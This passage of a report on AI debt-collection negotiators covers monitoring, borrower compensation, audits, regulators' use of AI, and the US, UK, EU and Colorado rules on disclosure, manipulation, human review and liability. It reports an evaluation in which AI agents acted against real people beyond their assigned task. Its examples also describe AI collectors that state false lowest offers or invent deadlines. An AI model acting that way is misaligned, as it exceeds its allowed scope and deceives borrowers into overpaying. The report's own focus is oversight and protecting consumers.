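| Borrowers who ask for a person and do not reach one | More than 5% in a week | Make fewer calls until staff can keep up |

A weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces that chance to about 5%, but makes the check slower to detect a real fault. The lender could use the more sensitive trigger to start an investigation and the stricter one to pause the system. The lender doesn't need a statistical test for threats of arrest, because even one is wrong.

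Someone whose pay does not depend on how much debt is collected should decide whether to pause the system. The lender should suspend late fees and negative credit reports for anyone who cannot reach it because of the pause.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, beyond their assigned task. AISI paused its riskiest tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designed the tests. It resumed most of its testing about two months after reporting the incident. A lender should likewise say in advance what it must fix before calls restart, because pressure to resume will grow with every day of lost collections.

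### Correcting past agreements

To compensate borrowers who have already agreed to bad terms, the lender can use the version records to list everyone who dealt with the faulty system. It can then compare each agreement with the best terms the policy allowed at the time.

Suppose a borrower agreed to pay $1,580 over 20 months, at $79 a month, and has made eight payments, totaling $632. Under the correct $1,400 settlement, they still owe $768, or $64 a month for the remaining twelve months. If they had already paid the full $1,580, the lender would owe them $180 plus interest.

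Some harm goes beyond the overpayment. If the plan failed because it was too expensive, the lender should remove the late fees it charged, correct any report it made to a credit bureau, and withdraw the account from any outside collector. A borrower who missed rent may have lost much more than $180, so the lender would have to assess that case individually.

The lender should pay without waiting for claims, but it should first confirm which borrowers overpaid. In the screening example, paying $180 on all 10,890 flagged calls would cost almost $2 million, while paying only the 900 real cases would cost $162,000. Reading every flagged transcript at $25 an hour would add about $18,000. If the records don't show whether a borrower overpaid, paying anyway costs the lender only $180.

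Some borrowers will have received better terms than the policy allowed. The lender should honour those agreements, because the borrowers relied on them and the mistake was the lender's.

### Incident reports and outside audits

After a serious fault, the lender should write a report covering the versions involved, the number of borrowers affected, how the fault was found and how long it lasted. The time from the first harmful call to the fault's discovery is especially useful because it shows how well the monitoring works. If a borrower's lawyer finds the fault after nine months, for example, that suggests a problem with the monitoring as well as the system.

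A supplier that learns of a fault from one lender should warn the other lenders that rent the same model.

An outside auditor can check this monitoring, but only with enough access. If the lender picks the transcripts, it can leave out calls in which the system behaved badly. The auditor should select the sample, and should be able to phone the live system as a test borrower whose account looks like any other.

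It should also check that the archive is complete. If the phone company billed the lender for 1,000,000 calls and the archive contains 990,000, then 10,000 calls are missing. That is ten times the number of manipulative calls in the earlier example, so even a perfect review of the archive could miss most of the harm.

### How regulators monitor firms

Regulators have begun to use AI to monitor the firms they supervise. The FCA plans to become an "agentic regulator" that uses AI to automate more of its supervision, analyse firms' activities and intervene faster, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

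The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is turning to AI partly because of the number of firms it oversees. It regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise roughly 60,000 more businesses for compliance with money laundering rules, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). Its 2026/27 work programme includes using generative AI to streamline supervision and sort the information firms submit. In June its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it draws on a billion rows of data a day.

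Rathi said in a draft speech for an October event that agents could also help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would still make the difficult judgements. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports that the FCA is considering this.

Much of this work is therefore still planned or exploratory, and the most specific example concerns trading. Debt collection calls would be harder to monitor in the same way. A regulator would need lenders to send comparable records of the offers available, the offers made and the payments that followed.

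The FCA also plans to test how firms use AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Direct testing could reveal faults that firms leave out of their own reports.

False alarms are a problem for regulators too. Suppose 1% of the 35,500 firms mistreat their customers, and a regulator's software catches 90% of those firms but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag about 3,800 firms, of which only about 320 had mistreated their customers. Staff would have to investigate each flagged firm before taking action against it.

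## What the law requires and who is responsible

Few laws mention AI debt collectors. Borrowers rely mostly on older rules about lending and collection, which apply whether or not the lender or collector uses AI. Some places are adding rules about automated decisions, but several of these are not yet in force.

In Britain, the FCA applies its existing rules to AI, chiefly the Consumer Duty. The Mills Review, an FCA report on AI in retail finance, did not recommend separate rules for AI, according to Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review*. In the United States, the main federal law on debt collection dates from 1977. The most detailed new requirements are in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers automated decisions about lending, jobs, housing and other services. Colorado's attorney general adopted rules under the bill in November 2026. The rules expressly cover loan servicing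 and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The European Union has an AI Act and a new directive on consumer credit.

| Rule | Main requirement | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty (Britain) | Avoid foreseeable harm to customers | In force |
| Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (US) | No false, abusive or unfair collection | In force |
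| AI Act, ban on manipulation (EU) | No manipulation that causes significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act, disclosure (EU) | Tell people they are dealing with AI | In force since August 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | Consider hardship terms before enforcing a debt | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | Notice, reasons and human review | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
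| Rules under that law (Colorado) | Deadlines and standards for review | Adopted in November 2026 |
| Customer service law (California) | Try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes | Enacted, starts in January 2027 |
| Debt collection rule (New York City) | Limits on harassment by collectors | Adopted in February 2026, start date under revision |
| Chatbot rule (New York City) | No endless automated loops | Proposed in October 2026 |

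Colorado cannot enforce its law until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI, according to Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter about hiring. xAI sued over an earlier version of the law. As National Law Review notes, the new version removes the duties on algorithmic discrimination that were at the core of the lawsuit, so much of the case may no longer matter.

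### Saying that the caller is a machine

The EU has the clearest disclosure rule. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, the firm that builds a conversational system must design it so that people are told they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A European lender therefore cannot leave the disclosure until the end of the call, when the borrower may already have agreed to pay.

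American federal law requires collectors to say that they are collecting a debt, but it does not require them to disclose that they are using AI. It does restrict artificial voices, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A firm therefore generally needs a person's consent before using one to call a mobile phone. Borrowers often give consent without noticing, by putting a phone number on a loan application. They can withdraw it later, and a firm that keeps calling can owe them $500 or more per call.

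Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 requires a "clear and conspicuous notice" before an automated system influences an important decision. A firm can comply by posting a prominent public notice, such as a link, close to the point of contact, but someone who answers a phone call may never see it. A separate Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on the same day and requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Most of its other provisions concern teenagers and self-harm, so it was probably not written with debt collectors in mind.

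The FCA has no specific rule requiring an automated caller to disclose that it is a machine. But according to the FCA's summary, the Consumer Duty requires firms to communicate in a way that meets customers' information needs. A firm whose system claimed to be human when a borrower asked would almost certainly breach that duty.

### Not deceiving or pressuring the borrower

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans false statements, harassment and unfair methods in debt collection. It covers collection agencies and many debt buyers, but generally not lenders that collect debts owed to them in their own names. Those lenders must still obey a federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, but borrowers cannot sue to enforce it.

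In the running example, a borrower who has lost a job qualifies for a $1,400 settlement. If an agency's AI says "$1,580 is the lowest we go", it has made a false statement to collect a debt, which the Act forbids. If it offers $1,580 without mentioning the $1,400 settlement, the borrower loses the same $180, but a violation is much less clear and the call is harder to challenge, because the Act does not generally require a collector to volunteer its best terms.

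Federal rules also limit how often a collector can phone. They presume harassment if the collector calls more than seven times in seven days about one debt, or calls again within a week of speaking to the borrower, unless the borrower has agreed to the call. The Chinese AI described earlier called people back within hours of a promise to pay, which an American agency could not do without the borrower's consent.

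These laws remain in force, but federal supervision of collectors has weakened. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, some of them about debt collection, and has planned few examinations for 2026. Private lawsuits and state officials therefore matter more now.

British rules deal more directly with pressure. The FCA's consumer credit rules bar firms from pressuring customers to pay in unreasonably large amounts or to borrow more to clear a debt. An AI that responded to a borrower's hardship by suggesting they borrow from a sister could break this rule without saying anything false.

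#### The European ban on manipulation

The AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the techniques seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made. The techniques must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

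An invented deadline could easily meet the first two conditions, but losing $180 may not be significant harm unless it causes the borrower to miss rent. The ban covers a technique's effects as well as its aims, so it might apply to a system that learned to invent deadlines during training. The firm could argue that the ban does not apply, because its wording includes "purposefully".

For ordinary cases, an older EU law on unfair commercial practices is probably more useful. It prohibits misleading statements even if they cause no significant harm, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that it can apply to companies that collect consumer debts.

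### Considering hardship terms

The new Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders, where appropriate, to try reasonable hardship measures before they start enforcement proceedings. These measures must take the borrower's circumstances into account and can include a longer repayment schedule, a payment holiday, a lower interest rate or partial forgiveness. Member states must also make independent debt advice available at little or no cost.

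These provisions will take time to have much effect, because the directive mostly leaves loans that existed on 20 November 2026 under the old rules, and few of the loans it covers can be overdue yet. Some countries' laws already go further.

A similar FCA rule requires lenders to treat customers in arrears with forbearance and due consideration. American federal law has no general equivalent for credit cards and personal loans. An American lender that fails to apply its own job-loss discount can therefore resolve the inconsistency by abolishing the discount. Strict penalties for missed discounts could even encourage this, unless the law also requires lenders to offer some help.

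### Reaching a person

A right to speak to someone is different from a right to have a decision reviewed. An employee who answers within 15 minutes but can only repeat the $1,580 offer satisfies only the first right.

California's law concerns consumers' access to a human. Because of its revenue threshold, it will cover a large bank but not a small agency that collects for one. Businesses also only have to try to meet the 15-minute limit, so consumers may still face long queues.

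Besides proposing its chatbot rule, New York City adopted a debt collection rule called SHIELD ("Stopping Harassment and Intimidation and Ensuring Lawful Debt Collection") in February 2026. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which adopted the rule, later proposed changing its effective date, with a hearing on 17 September, according to DCWP's *SHIELD Rule Effective Date* (2026).

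In Britain, the Consumer Duty requires firms to provide support that meets customers' needs but sets no time limit. The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use their own AI agents to deal with them. A firm should work out how to recognise such an agent, what its user has allowed it to do, and how the user can get support if something goes wrong, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026).

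### Having a person reconsider the decision

Under the definition of "meaningful human review" in Colorado's law, the reviewer must have training for the task and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and cannot simply default to the system's answer. They must also know what the system is for, what information it uses, its main limitations and the principal factors behind its output.

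For a debt settlement, the primary evidence would include the call recording, the borrower's documents and the hardship policy. An employee who saw only a screen reading "offer within policy" would not meet the definition.

#### Which systems the law covers

The law applies when an automated system influences a decision about a person's access to a financial or lending service, or about terms that substantially affect that access. It does not cover a system that only communicates a decision. A lender might therefore argue that its LLM is exempt because a separate offer engine sets the terms.

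That argument would not exempt the engine. The law defines automated decision-making to include any technology that uses computation on personal data to help make a decision, with exceptions for tools such as calculators and some spreadsheets. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to confirm that fixed "if-then" rules fall outside the law because they exercise no discretion of their own. That exemption could leave borrowers with no right to a review when an engine's rules omit a discount.

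Firms cannot avoid the law just by having a person make the decision. Under the adopted rules, a system's score or recommendation counts as an influence if the decision-maker saw it before or during the decision, unless the firm can show otherwise. Staney lists evidence that would help the firm, including that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, had enough time to do so, and reached a decision that differed from the system's output. A firm whose collector just reads a suggested settlement to the borrower off a screen would have little such evidence.

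#### How a request works

After an unfavourable decision, the firm has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. If the borrower asks for a review, the firm must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days. The firm may not use AI in the review.

Suppose a lender refuses hardship terms and the borrower agrees to pay $79 a month. The explanation for the refusal arrives on day 30, the borrower requests a review on day 40, and the review decision comes on day 85. By then, the borrower will have made two or three payments. The law does not require the lender to suspend payments in the meantime.

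Federal law requires lenders to explain why they turned down an application for credit, but its definition of "adverse action" excludes actions connected with a default on the account. A borrower who is behind on a credit card and doesn't get a repayment plan therefore usually has no federal right to a reason.

However, the process works only if the firm recognises that it made an unfavourable decision. If the AI misses the job loss, the firm's records show an ordinary borrower who accepted a routine $1,580 settlement. The firm would see no refusal that it needed to explain, and the borrower would not know there was anything to review. It is also debatable whether an extra $180 restricts access to a service enough to count as an "adverse outcome" under the law.

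#### When a firm can decline

The law requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft gave the strongest protection to people facing severe and irreversible denials of basic needs, and reversed the usual presumption for them. Few disputes over a card settlement would involve such a denial.

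The phrase "commercially reasonable" suggests comparing the cost of a review with the amount at stake. At $25 an hour, a 45-minute review costs $18.75, which seems modest beside a $180 overpayment but expensive for a $42 debt. A lender could use cheap AI calls to pursue the $42 and then decline a review on the grounds that the amount is too small to justify one. A fairer test would count reviews as part of the cost of the automated system.

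#### Human review in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them, the person affected can usually obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A refusal of hardship terms could count as a significant effect, though a small difference in a settlement might not. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Like Colorado's presumption, the ruling makes it harder to avoid the rules by having an employee simply approve the computer's output.

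The Consumer Credit Directive adds a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay a new loan. It does not extend that right to negotiations over an existing debt.

Britain loosened its version of the GDPR restriction in February 2026. Firms can now automate more decisions, but they must still tell people about significant ones and let them comment, contest the result and get human intervention.

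### The dispute over human review

Business groups object to Colorado's requirements partly because of the timetable. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a trade body for lenders, warned in September that firms might have two months or less to prepare once the rules were settled. AFSA (2026) said firms would need qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and a way to document each case. Crenshaw asked for at least a year and argued that the draft rules' standard for human review went further than the law.

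A stronger objection from lenders is that a system negotiating with tens of thousands of borrowers could produce more requests than any staff could handle, which would eliminate the savings that made it practical to negotiate small debts. Whether this happens depends on how many borrowers make requests.

Suppose a lender turns down 4,000 requests for better terms each month and a review takes 45 minutes.

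| Borrowers who ask for a review | Reviews a month | Staff time | Cost at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 30 hours | $750 |
| 10% | 400 | 300 hours | $7,500 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,500 hours | $37,500 |

Experience with American health insurance suggests the first row may be closest. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. Borrowers may behave differently, especially if they have AI agents that can request a review with almost no effort. But the lenders' argument that reviews are unworkable would be more persuasive with figures on how many requests they receive.

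A right to review also protects few people if few ask for it. Advocates have pressed Colorado on this problem. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that people need to know the grounds of a decision before they can challenge it. An unemployed borrower who is told "You did not qualify" has nothing to dispute, but one who is told "our records show no change in your employment" can see the mistake immediately. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer and children's organisations also asked for stronger rules.

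The right to correct personal data also depends on review. A borrower can tell the lender to record the job loss, but Colorado's law does not let people demand corrections to predictions or scores. An estimate that the borrower can afford $1,580 would therefore remain unless a reviewer overrode it.

A lender could avoid much of this conflict by fixing obvious errors without a formal review. If a borrower sends proof of a job loss, the lender can rerun the offer engine, which would return $1,400. Reviewers would then have more time for disputes that the rules do not settle, such as whether a bereavement should count as hardship.

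### Whether reviewers correct machines or defer to them

Human review helps only if reviewers notice mistakes. None of the experiments below involved debt, but they give some idea of when people do.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

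*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found better judgement among staff who screen reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff use a risk score, and a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about each family, so they did not have to rely on the score alone.

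Overriding an algorithm can make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendations on releasing defendants before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when overriding it. The remaining judges did better, which suggests that they had useful information or used it more skilfully.

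These findings support Colorado's insistence on primary evidence. A reviewer who sees the system's offer first may anchor on it, as the radiologists did. The lender could instead give the reviewer the recording and the hardship policy, ask what the borrower should have received, and only then show the system's offer.

The time a reviewer spends on each decision also matters. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is accurate, a person formally made every decision, but almost nobody received a review in the sense of Colorado's law.

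A poor review can also leave a borrower worse off. Suppose 100 borrowers ask for reviews of wrong decisions, and reviewers correct 20. The other 80 have now been told in writing that a person examined the case and agreed with the decision, which may discourage them from complaining elsewhere.

### Keeping records

American collection agencies must keep records of their compliance for three years after their last activity on a debt. If they record phone calls, they must also keep each recording for three years. An agency therefore cannot limit the privacy risk by deleting most audio after six months, as a lender outside these rules might.

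Colorado's law requires deployers to keep, for at least three years after a decision, the records needed to show compliance. These may include the system's version numbers and a log of changes. Developers must keep similar records and notify deployers of important updates within a reasonable time. But the law does not specifically require a firm to save the list of offers available during a call, which is often the best evidence of a missed discount.

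In Britain and the EU, borrowers can ask a firm for a copy of their personal data, usually free and within a month. The copy can include a call recording, but probably not a hardship policy that the firm applies to everyone. The borrower may therefore be able to prove what the AI said but not what it should have offered.

Businesses are particularly reluctant to disclose scores. Colorado's October draft would have let people see a system's scores and predictions about them, and Crenshaw objected that this could expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. In debt collection, disclosure would also affect bargaining, because a borrower who learned that the lender estimated they could pay $1,600 would understand why it had refused to go below $1,580.

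### Who answers for one harmful agreement

Suppose a lender hires a collection agency. The agency rents an AI negotiator from a software vendor, which built it on a model from a large AI company. A borrower mentions losing a job and asks for the lowest settlement. The system replies that $1,580 is the lowest available, although the lender's policy allows $1,400. The borrower accepts a 20-month plan.

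Any of the four firms could have caused this.

| Firm | Possible fault | Evidence it probably holds |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Never told the agency about the discount | Hardship policy, account history, contract with the agency |
| Agency | Left the discount out of the settings | Settings, complaints, payment records |
| Software vendor | Sold software that failed to record the job loss | Call recording, available offers, version history |
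| Model developer | Released an update that followed instructions less reliably | Test results and update history |

The borrower has the text message confirming the plan and may remember the call. Identifying the cause requires comparing the lender's policy with the vendor's log, but the two firms may have no contract with each other. The agency should therefore secure access to the vendor's records before the first call, while it still has some bargaining power.

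#### In the United States

The agency is the easiest firm for the borrower to sue. Under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, it can have to compensate the borrower for the $180, pay up to $1,000 more, and cover the borrower's legal fees. The borrower does not generally have to prove that the agency meant to deceive. The agency can defend itself by showing that the error was unintentional and occurred despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it, so the case could depend on its testing and monitoring records.

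Borrowers have only one year to sue. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the year normally starts on the date of the violation, even if the borrower discovers the violation later. Someone who learns about the discount in month 18 of the plan is probably too late, unless the agency has since repeated the false statement.

This Act usually does not cover the lender, though state law may make it responsible for its agency's conduct. The Act might cover the software vendor, because it applies to businesses that regularly collect debts owed to others, "directly or indirectly". A vendor whose system negotiates payments for a share of the proceeds looks much more like a collector than one that only supplies software. The developer of a general-purpose model is the hardest to hold responsible, because it may know nothing about the debt or even that an agency uses its model.

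Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law's rules on notices and reviews, and the law would not give the borrower another way to sue. Firms usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's law department $46,190 for this work in the financial year that began in July 2026, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

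The law divides liability between deployers and developers, but only for unlawful discrimination. Suppose the AI missed a borrower's job loss because it understood one ethnic group's dialect poorly, and a court found the vendor 60% at fault and the agency 40%. On damages of $10,000, the vendor would owe $6,000 and the agency $4,000. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, the borrower might recover only the agency's part, because the law does not require one firm to pay another's share.

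A developer is liable under these provisions only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, advertised or agreed. A company that sells a model specifically for debt settlement would struggle to deny that it intended this use. One that sells a general model could argue that it never knew the vendor had built it into a negotiator. The law also voids contracts in which one of these firms promises to cover another firm's liability for that other firm's discrimination. A vendor therefore cannot use its market power to make a small agency pay for the vendor's discrimination.

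#### In Britain and the EU

A British borrower can complain to the lender or the agency, which normally has eight weeks to respond, and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman can order compensation without first working out which supplier wrote the faulty code, so the borrower avoids much of the difficulty with evidence that an American borrower would face.

Albu reports that the FCA holds regulated firms and their senior managers responsible for an AI system whether the firm builds or buys it. The FCA expects them to understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls work in real time. It can act against a senior manager personally if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

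What counts as reasonable is still uncertain. For example, a manager may have approved a system that passed every test and then failed after a supplier's update. Freshfields (2026) reports that the Mills Review expects more autonomous AI to put increasing pressure on the rules for senior managers. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the FCA's October examples of good and poor practice did little to clarify what it expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). A manager could reduce the risk by recording who approved each version, what evidence they saw and who had the power to stop it.

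Software vendors may come under the FCA's rules too. Collecting debts on behalf of others is a regulated activity in Britain, and calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it from authorisation. The developer of a general model would normally fall outside these rules. Britain also has a regime for overseeing suppliers that are critical to the financial system, but it is meant to prevent major disruption, not to compensate a borrower who overpaid.

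The EU's updated law on defective products covers software that goes on sale from 9 December 2026. It applies to injury, damaged property and lost data, but not to purely financial losses, so it would not help a borrower recover $180 from the vendor or the model developer. The borrower would claim against the lender or the agency, and that firm would have to rely on its contract with its supplier to get the money back.
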